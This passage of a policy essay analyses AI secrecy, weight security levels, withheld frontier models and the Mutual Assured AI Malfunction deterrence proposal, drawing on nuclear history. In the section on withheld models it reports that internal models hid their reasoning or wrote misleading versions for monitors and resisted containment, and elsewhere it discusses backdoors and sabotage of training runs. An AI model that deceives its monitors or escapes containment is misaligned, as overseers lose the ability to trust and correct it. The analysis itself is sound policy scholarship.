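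AI developers can also demonstrate a capability without explaining it, much as the United States did with stealth. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for the model's ability. The proof contains little information about how Anthropic trained the model, but it is also weak evidence of what the model could do in a war.

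Showing that something is possible helps imitators even if they learn nothing else. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, without publishing how it was trained. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even if that is true, keeping its own weights secret did not preserve OpenAI's lead for long.

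### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The Manhattan Project combined protection with concealment. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and most of them knew only their own part of the work. Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where scientists designed the bomb, did not appear on maps. Families travelled there under code names, and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. Senior scientists were less restricted in what they could share with each other, because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a regular colloquium where they could discuss one another's problems.

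These measures kept out German and Japanese spies and hid the project from Congress and the public, but they failed against the Soviet Union, an ally at the time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein for this assessment, suggests that hiding the project from American politicians may have diverted effort from catching Soviet spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut it off.

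Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall both worked at Los Alamos, so compartmentalization did little to keep important information from them. The Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which made them somewhat more confident that it was not American disinformation. The design also helped them work around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's supply, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviets to build, but their poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. A stolen AI training method could likewise help a state that cannot buy enough chips.

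The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from spies, so perfect secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously rechecked everything they received, though he agrees that the spies spared them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway, on the reasonable ground that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. A delay of two years could matter a great deal. In 1948 Stalin turned down Kim Il Sung's request to support an invasion of South Korea. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

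The United States also gave away a good deal voluntarily. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. Officials believed that a democratic public should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and couldn't discuss. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of engineers. Groves had held back the most advanced technical details, but his critics thought the outline itself would save a rival time because it showed which routes had worked. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. Nobody can say how many months the report saved the Soviets, since they used it together with the stolen documents.

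Congress then went to the other extreme with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of fissile material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. The rule came too late to keep the plutonium bomb design from the Soviet Union, but it cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, which still tested its own bomb in October 1952. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. The rule probably made the details harder to find, but the difficulty of getting fissile material seems to have delayed other countries far more.

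A "born secret" rule for AI would have less support from controls on physical materials, since chips are easier to get than plutonium, and it would apply to many more people. A graduate student who worked out a better way to train a model could break the law by emailing it to a friend. Wellerstein also warns scientists in other fields that secrecy controls, once introduced, do not go away quickly, whether or not they stop a technology from spreading.

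### Security levels and stolen weights

The usual scale for measuring how well AI is protected comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

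| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disloyal employees | Interfaces that make it hard for authorised staff to copy weights; two independent layers of defence |
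| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave relies on file size, the one physical property that makes weights hard to steal. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs about 230 days to copy a two-terabyte model. By then somebody may have noticed the theft, and the model may be out of date. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and disruptive.

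They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Laboratories rarely publish enough to show which security level they have reached. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 now, which would stop criminals but not a determined state. That estimate may be too high. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, through access meant for a contractor, on the day the company began its limited release. Using a model gives an intruder much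 less than having its weights would, but SL3 is supposed to protect against misuse of insiders' access.

A laboratory's methods are harder to guard than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which a laboratory's techniques could leak, and some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to reveal in conversation at a party. Limiting the speed of an internet connection can't prevent that kind of leak. Someone who steals the weights gets one finished model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. The main remedy the paper proposes is to divide people and information into compartments, as the Manhattan Project did, so that few employees know the whole.

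### Security against a superpower

Hendrycks and colleagues think that laboratories should not try to keep their secrets from a rival superpower. They call such security implausible and expect it to take years of extreme effort. Laboratories would have to part with many of their Chinese researchers and move the remaining staff to an isolated site. The United States hurt itself this way during the Cold War, when it deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations and he went on to build missiles for China.

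They would settle for security against well-resourced terrorist groups and against employees who might leak a model out of conviction. That is roughly SL3 by RAND's definitions, so if the estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is right, the leading laboratories may already be close to it. They would stop there because a model that could help make biological weapons would be more dangerous if it were public than if the Chinese government had it, since terrorists are much more likely than a government to use it for that.

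Others want laboratories to reach SL5, the highest security level. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to get there, and a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole company to work in a sealed facility. Most laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

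Nevo's reply largely answers the worry about isolating the workforce when it comes to protecting weights. It works less well for methods, because the people who invent them have to know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting methods at the two highest levels would mean restricting researchers' travel and communications, vetting them to government standards and housing them in shielded facilities. A country could therefore end up with very secure weights and methods that leak rather easily. That would still be an improvement, because a rival would need time and a lot of computing power to turn a stolen method into a model.

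Weak protection may help stability, because a state that can steal its rival's best model has less to fear from falling behind and so less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to, and gives this as one reason to doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights among the milder steps on their escalation ladder, next to covert attacks on training runs.

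However, theft narrows a lead only if the stolen model stays useful. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an intelligence recursion that compresses ten years of progress into one. A model stolen six months earlier would then be about five years behind, measured by the pace of progress before the recursion. The thief would have to keep stealing models and would need enough chips to run them. Theft would therefore reassure rivals least during a recursion, when they would be most afraid of falling behind.

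A developer can also use ambiguity to protect its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies announce they have hidden backdoors in their models, so that a thief who used a stolen model might expose itself to attack. Even a bluff could delay the thief. Soviet scientists spent a long time checking genuine documents for much the same reason.

### Models held back from release

AI companies have always tested models privately before selling them, but in 2026 the gap between private and public models became a public issue. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September it planned a broad release that would at first limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers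 ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. The company said it had no plans to release the model and described such exploratory models as a normal part of research (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

In November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training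 new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

These models do not seem to be a deterrent. They could influence a rival because their existence is public knowledge, unlike that of the Doomsday Machine. But a deterrent needs a threat as well as a capability, and neither company has threatened to do anything with them. A model that its makers cannot reliably control would also be a poor means of retaliation.

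Withholding a model from the public gives rival governments some reassurance, because it keeps dangerous capabilities from criminals in every country and shows that the company will give up some revenue for safety. But rival governments worry more about the capabilities of American laboratories than about the products on sale, and a company can still use a withheld model to build the next one. Companies also have selfish reasons to withhold models. As AI Frontiers points out, a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

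How alarming this looks depends on how common withholding is. Suppose a rival's intelligence service thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American laboratory has begun an intelligence recursion. It also thinks that a laboratory doing so would have a 90 percent chance of releasing nothing for six months. If ordinary laboratories go that long without a release only 10 percent of the time, then six months of silence should raise the service's estimate to

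(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 percent

If ordinary laboratories are silent 60 percent of the time, because of safety tests or the cost of serving customers, the same silence raises the estimate only to about 27 percent. Routine withholding makes any one silence less alarming. It also deprives rivals of a warning sign. An intelligence service that used to learn about American AI by buying a subscription would have to rely more on spies.

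Secrecy may not reassure allies either. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the US government's early access to a model and its use of export controls as signs of its growing control over who may use frontier AI. A country without access to frontier models has to guess what they can do.

Secrecy also leaves the laboratories' own government uncertain about what they have built. AI Frontiers says American policymakers are "flying blind" about internal models and that companies should tell the government about their most capable systems and their security plans. Companies could do this in confidence, without informing rivals. But Green and Long describe how few American officials can see all of their government's secret military programmes, so a report restricted to a handful of readers might not reach the people who have to make decisions.

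### Visibility or deliberate opacity

MAIM depends on rivals being able to see a good deal of each other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn about one another's AI projects through espionage and inspections, so that they do not attack a data centre that only serves a chatbot. They are wary of superpower-proof security partly because of its cost and partly because a state that cannot see into a rival's project may assume the worst about it.

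Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite policy for the United States. The country would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. It would also harden the projects and keep enemies uncertain about how advanced they were, where to strike and how the United States would respond. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. The policy would also keep an American victory possible.

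In the notation used earlier for nuclear deterrence, an attack looks worthwhile if p × G > q × C. Secrecy lowers p, the attack's chance of success, because the attacker doesn't know what to hit. The threat of retaliation is meant to raise q and C, the likelihood and the harm of punishment, although vagueness about the response could weaken the threat. But secrecy can also raise G, the gain from stopping the project, because an attacker who can't see how close a rival is to superintelligence may fear that it is very close. If secrecy halves p and doubles G, p × G doesn't change. An attacker who can't find the one dangerous project might also strike every large data centre it can find.

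The size of the American submarine force was public and only its whereabouts were secret, so secrecy protected the force without making it look larger. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for a project to disclose how much compute it has and whether AI systems are running its research, while keeping its weights and methods secret. These disclosures would reassure a rival only if the rival could verify them.

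## The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's March 2025 proposal for MAIM begins with a rival state trying to build superintelligence. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may endanger every country, including the one that built it. Because both outcomes are bad for other states, the Center for AI Safety expected them to sabotage the project or threaten to (*AI Safety Newsletter #49*).

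*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even a sincere promise could not rule out an accident, and that risk would worry America's allies as well.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attacks" for one state's attempts to disable or delay another's AI project, by means ranging from a computer virus to a missile. They infer that states will launch such attacks to stop a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds. A government considering a bid should therefore expect a rival to disable its project in time, so it either doesn't start or stops short of whatever would provoke an attack. If every capable state reasons this way, the result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

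In a comment under the critique by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the proposal explains that a rival's AI is threatening when it is much better than one's own, regardless of its absolute capability. Two countries whose AI capabilities are sure to stay close have little reason to attack each other's data centres. An intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous capability gap, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a bid for dominance but consider ordinary AI development tolerable.

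### Whether the stand-off already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM is already the default. They argue that no government has to sign anything and that states only have to recognise the position they are in. This argument combines a claim about vulnerability with a prediction about how states will behave.

It is fairly easy to accept that AI projects are vulnerable for now, but less clear how much lasting damage an attack would do. Big data centres are above ground, and nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most laboratories remarkably lax.

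MAIM's prediction that states will sabotage rival AI projects is harder to accept. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on the writer Robert Wright's argument that, if current projections are right, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American AI programmes. The reader wondered whether the apparent lack of sabotage means that adversaries expect espionage to keep them close enough. This apparent lack is weak evidence against the prediction, because successful covert sabotage would go unnoticed and MAIM only predicts attacks on projects that seem close to a recursion. But it suggests that vulnerability alone does not lead to attacks.

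Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint to continue for a while. Policymakers have never dealt with a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change, especially if a rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. MAIM is therefore better described as a stand-off that might form once the danger became obvious than as one that already exists.

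### An earlier call for airstrikes

The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an article in Time magazine called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*. He wrote that governments should agree to shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power anyone may use, with no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

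Yudkowsky wanted governments to uphold a multinational agreement by force, and he told them not to present this as a conflict between national interests. MAIM relies on national interests and can start without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unworkable because states want the capabilities it would ban and cannot verify that others are complying, so each would carry on in secret. They expect agreements to grow out of threats. Both proposals would risk war to stop a project, but under Yudkowsky's a country would at least know which rule it had broken.

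### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank maiming attacks from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. Their example has four thresholds above ordinary spying.

| Threshold crossed | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| None (espionage) | Spies on developers' messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights; quietly degrades training runs; makes chips fail more often |
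| Overt sabotage | Launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deletes code |
| Kinetic attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants physically, for instance with missiles |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once; threatens targets unrelated to AI |

Proponents hope that states will rarely need to go beyond cyberattacks. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might corrupt the weights a little at a time, so that the finished model performs poorly. Such sabotage would be difficult to detect because training results are hard to predict even without interference. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

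The ladder lets a state show that it is serious without starting a war. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, a state alarmed by a rival's project would begin with mild attacks and make clear that worse would follow. If the rival ignored them, refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres, the attacker would know much more about its intentions. This assumes that the rival sees each attack as a warning about AI, not the start of a larger campaign. It might easily misread an attack on a power station during a crisis over Taiwan.

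### Keeping the regime steady

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM, like MAD, would have to be maintained. Their first concern is that a data centre fortified against all sabotage would be as destabilising as a nationwide missile defence, because its owner could pursue superintelligence without fear of interference. They want formal understandings, like the ABM Treaty, against building such data centres, partly because even a rumour of one could alarm a rival.

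They also want each side to spell out its escalation ladder in advance and make its readiness to attack common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Otherwise a state might mistake a limited cyberattack for something worse. They would also stop chip smuggling to keep large stocks of chips from extremists and reckless regimes, which clear threats do little to deter.

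*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states get better at cyberattacks, because a state that can sabotage a training run this way has less need of missiles. It would have large data centres built far from cities, as the superpowers did with many missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. That makes the data centres more tempting targets, but supporters of MAIM can accept this because it also makes a threat to attack them easier to believe.

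Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would let them spare harmless data centres. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory. AI systems might eventually carry out some of the inspections. They could read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might leave with its secrets. Rivals could also install joint off-switches.

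Inspections are in some tension with developing better cyberattacks, because an inspector who learns what a data centre is for also learns whether it is worth attacking, and perhaps how. A government planning a secret recursion would resist inspections for that reason, and a government with no such plan might too.

### Will states do this, and should they?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs a prediction with a recommendation. The defender who commented on their critique concedes that the paper could have been clearer. On his reading, it describes a situation in which states can already spy on and cripple one another's AI projects and have a motive to do so. He also reads it as recommending that states preserve this mutual vulnerability even as technology erodes it, for instance by agreeing to keep their chips in a few large, visible places.

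Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A Pentagon planner might expect China to attack American data centres and conclude that the United States should fortify them. A safety researcher might think that MAIM would be good for the world but that no government will take the necessary risks.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), separates the two and puts a number on the descriptive claim. For simplicity he assumes that the United States is in the lead and China does the attacking. He adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. His three premises are roughly these:

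1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If it expects this, China will carry out maiming attacks to prevent it.
3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. He gives the first premise a probability of 70 percent and the other two 60 percent each, which yields

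0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

#### What China would expect

The first premise is about what China believes, so whether superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear forces matters only indirectly. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks a recursion would probably last long enough for China to notice. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can also report what a laboratory is doing without knowing where it will lead.

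Readers of the essay disagree about the 70 percent. One thinks it is too high, because the idea will seem outlandish to elderly party officials and Chinese technology executives can always tell them that China is only slightly behind. Another would raise it to 90 percent, because he expects the leadership to learn from cyberattacks that AI matters for security, and thinks that wanting to keep up with the United States is reason enough for sabotage. As a counterexample to his own view, he says that a false theory of genetics, approved by Stalin, held back the Soviet bioweapons programme for decades.

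Some recent evidence suggests that Chinese officials are worried about AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. At about the same time, the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping from their test environments. These fears of hacking and accidents fall well short of expecting the Communist Party to lose power, but they make it harder to argue that Beijing regards the whole subject as science fiction.

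#### Whether China would attack

Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The possible attacks he lists include hacking, paying American criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers, launching conventional missile strikes, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list.

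China's main motive for an attack would be to protect its sovereignty, since the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it disliked and would struggle to make a binding promise not to do so once it was dominant. Fear of retaliation would discourage an attack, and China might also believe that it could copy or steal American advances quickly enough to stay close. Cyberattacks are already routine between rivals, but missile strikes on civilian data centres are far outside accepted practice. Delaney thinks this would matter less if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

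#### Whether the United States would back down

Delaney defends the third premise by arguing that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A negotiated slowdown would give them most of what they want, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too. But American politicians might see compromise as weakness, or think that China was bluffing, since it has not acted on many of its "final warnings". The United States might also continue the work in fortified or scattered data centres. Given these arguments on both sides, 60 percent seems a reasonable guess.

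### Working with the estimate

Raising the probability of the first premise to 90 percent increases the 25 percent estimate to 32 percent, while cutting it to 30 percent lowers the estimate to 11 percent. Changing the second premise can have a larger effect. The reader who put the first premise at 90 percent also thought China was about 95 percent likely to use milder attacks but only about 20 percent likely to strike American soil directly. With those numbers, Delaney's calculation gives a 40 percent chance of MAIM for milder attacks and 8 percent for direct strikes, so the result depends heavily on whether hacking alone could cause a six-month delay.

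Delaney's numbers also imply a 30 percent chance that China never expects disempowerment, and a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to carry out attacks that cause the required delay. In the remaining 17 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), China carries out such attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Such attacks would therefore have a 40 percent chance of leading to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end. This need not mean war, since the United States might continue its project under attack.

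Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent. He doesn't have to, because he states the second and third premises as conditionals, and multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however closely the events are linked. But the two 60 percent figures must then be conditional too. It is easy to estimate a probability for an average situation and forget that the estimate should cover only the unusual situations in which the earlier premises hold.

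An invented example shows the possible error. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the danger is obvious to everyone and each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true. In the other, the danger is unclear and the chances are 50, 30 and 30 percent. The averages are still 70, 60 and 60 percent, but the chance that all three premises hold is now about 39 percent. Obvious danger could also make the third premise less likely, if it makes China more likely to attack but also makes the prize so attractive that the United States won't give it up. The 90 and 30 percent figures for that premise then swap, and the chance that all three hold falls to about 19 percent, although the averages stay the same.

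Delaney himself acknowledges one link between the premises, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The reader with the higher estimates gets about 60 percent for milder attacks by multiplying the premises' probabilities, but he expects the premises to be highly correlated.

Delaney's 25 percent estimate also leaves out the best result for MAIM, in which the United States sees the danger, never tries to race and suffers no attacks. His conclusion allows for this result, since it covers threats as well as actions, and he notes that an American government expecting to lose the contest might choose not to race visibly. But his second premise requires attacks that cause a delay, so the calculation counts perfect deterrence as a failure. The 25 percent is closer to the chance that sabotage succeeds and the United States then holds back. The chance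 that MAIM works in some form should be higher, though nobody has said by how much.

### Whether MAIM would be worth having

To assess the normative claim, Delaney compares three futures. MAIM might lead to a nuclear war, or to a slowdown negotiated by the United States and China. If China does not attack, the United States might race to superintelligence alone. How good the last two futures would be depends on whether researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

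His comparison can be written as an inequality. Let w be the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war, a the chance of solving alignment after a slowdown, and b the chance of solving it in an American race. Let S be the value of a future that the United States and China share, and U the value of one that the United States dominates. If nuclear war and loss of control both count as zero, MAIM is better when

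(1 − w) × a × S > b × U

Suppose that slowing down raises the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 percent, and that a shared future is worth 80 percent as much as an American one. MAIM is then better as long as the risk of nuclear war is below about 22 percent. If a shared future is worth only 60 percent as much, racing is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. People who agree about the strategic facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about MAIM if they differ enough on how bad it would be to share the future with the Chinese government.

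Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this comparison understates the danger of racing, because it assumes the race carries no risk of war. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence, such as attacks based on poor intelligence. In the example, if the race carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the tolerable risk under MAIM would rise from 22 to about 30 percent. This is a fair reply, so critics have to show that MAIM would add to the danger. Publicising the idea might do so, if it persuaded governments to plan attacks they would not otherwise have considered.

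Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI* but are undecided about MAIM. They cannot tell whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They think a long stand-off could help alignment by giving researchers more time. It could also hurt alignment, because states would want AI systems built to prevail over a powerful adversary, which might encourage those systems to seek power. They find deterrence most worth considering if there is solid evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead is close.

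Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of laboratory security and try to make Chinese leaders more aware of the dangers of a race. He suggests that someone who prefers the race should choose the hardening and threats of retaliation that he and Wildeford had outlined. Both could support research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

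### Seven conditions for MAD

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with MAD, and Hendrycks and colleagues drew the two side by side and labelled both stable. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work, building partly on earlier criticism by three RAND researchers. They judge whether each condition applies to MAIM.

| What MAD has | What Wildeford and Delaney find in MAIM | Met? |
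|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, with no unmistakable step to respond to | No |
| Attacks that are visible in time | Projects may be hidden, and their capabilities are hard to judge | No |
| Attackers that are easy to identify | AI could imitate another state's methods | No |
| A force that survives a first strike | Nobody knows if a state could hit back after an AI attack | Unclear |
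| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move | Unclear |
| Weapons that stay under control | Advanced AI might escape its makers | Unclear |
| Strong mutual understanding | Governments do not yet operate by MAIM's principles | No |

MAIM does not clearly meet any of the seven. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because parts of it treat AI as the weapon. The defender who commented on the critique objects that MAIM is about attacks on AI projects, whoever carries them out, and that it would not be hard to tell who had fired a missile at a data centre. He also doubts that sabotaging a rival's AI project would stop the rival from sabotaging one's own, because the rival's hackers and missiles are elsewhere and would survive. He still agrees that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD.

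### Prevention instead of retaliation

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja went further and argued that MAIM shouldn't be judged by how closely it resembles MAD. They called the parallel "pedagogical" and wrote that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. MAIM works by stopping a project early rather than by retaliating afterwards, so it needs no second strike. They argue that it doesn't need attribution either, because a government may abandon a project if it expects sabotage, even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

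They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Preventive attack is the more exact term for most of what they describe, since strategists usually reserve "preemption" for imminent threats. The Iranian example shows that a state might use force to stop a dangerous project. However, the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

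Their reply moves MAIM from deterrence by punishment to deterrence by denial, which is usually more reliable. In the notation used earlier, sabotage lowers p, the bid's chance of success. But MAIM also assumes that G, the gain from superintelligence, is enormous. If the prize is worth a hundred times what the project costs, and a failed bid loses only that cost, the expected gain from racing exceeds the cost unless sabotage succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related point from the RAND critics, that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try.

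Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. The racer would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. This is plausible, but MAIM would then only slow and steer the racer, which by definition would not be deterred.

This reply answers the objection about the missing second strike, at least where AI is concerned. Nuclear second strikes still matter, though, because a state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who bombs its data centres. Its nuclear forces may therefore protect its AI project.

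Sabotage can achieve only some of its aims without attribution. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, and general fear of it might discourage others. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival realises it has been attacked and has a good idea who did it and why. If a training run fails mysteriously, the victim might blame its own engineers and try again, or blame the wrong country.

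Red lines and visibility matter at least as much for prevention as for retaliation. Under MAD, a government can wait to respond until missiles have been launched or have landed, but MAIM requires it to act on a forecast about a project that may be months from completion, and it will sometimes be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that states can deter one another without defining their limits exactly.

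The fear of uncontrollable AI is half of the dilemma that MAIM starts from, whereas uncontrollable weapons would undermine MAD. This fear gives rivals a reason to attack and the leading state a reason to accept restraint.

Mutual understanding is probably the hardest condition for MAIM to meet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it, and they cite a saying from nuclear history that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to believe in MAIM, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became believable after two cities had been destroyed and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Governments may have to judge superintelligence without any comparable demonstration.

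The comparison with nuclear weapons holds mainly for the idea behind the ABM Treaty, that rivals can be safer if they agree to remain vulnerable. The long record of nuclear peace does not apply to MAIM, because it comes from deterring the use of finished weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on their first limits on strategic weapons until 1972, twenty-seven years after Hiroshima.

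## Would superintelligence defeat the nuclear triad?

MAIM assumes that the only state with superintelligence could threaten even a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival's nuclear forces would still protect it, it has much less reason to risk a war over another state's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from what they call "subnuclear dominance", in which the leading state can overpower others in most contests but still has to fear nuclear retaliation.

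In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if the United States lost the AI race and faced a rival with subnuclear dominance, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it probably couldn't stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, because few people would believe an American threat to start a nuclear war over those waters. Russia is already in a similar position. The American economy is about 15 times larger, but Russian nuclear weapons limit how far the United States can push.

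### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

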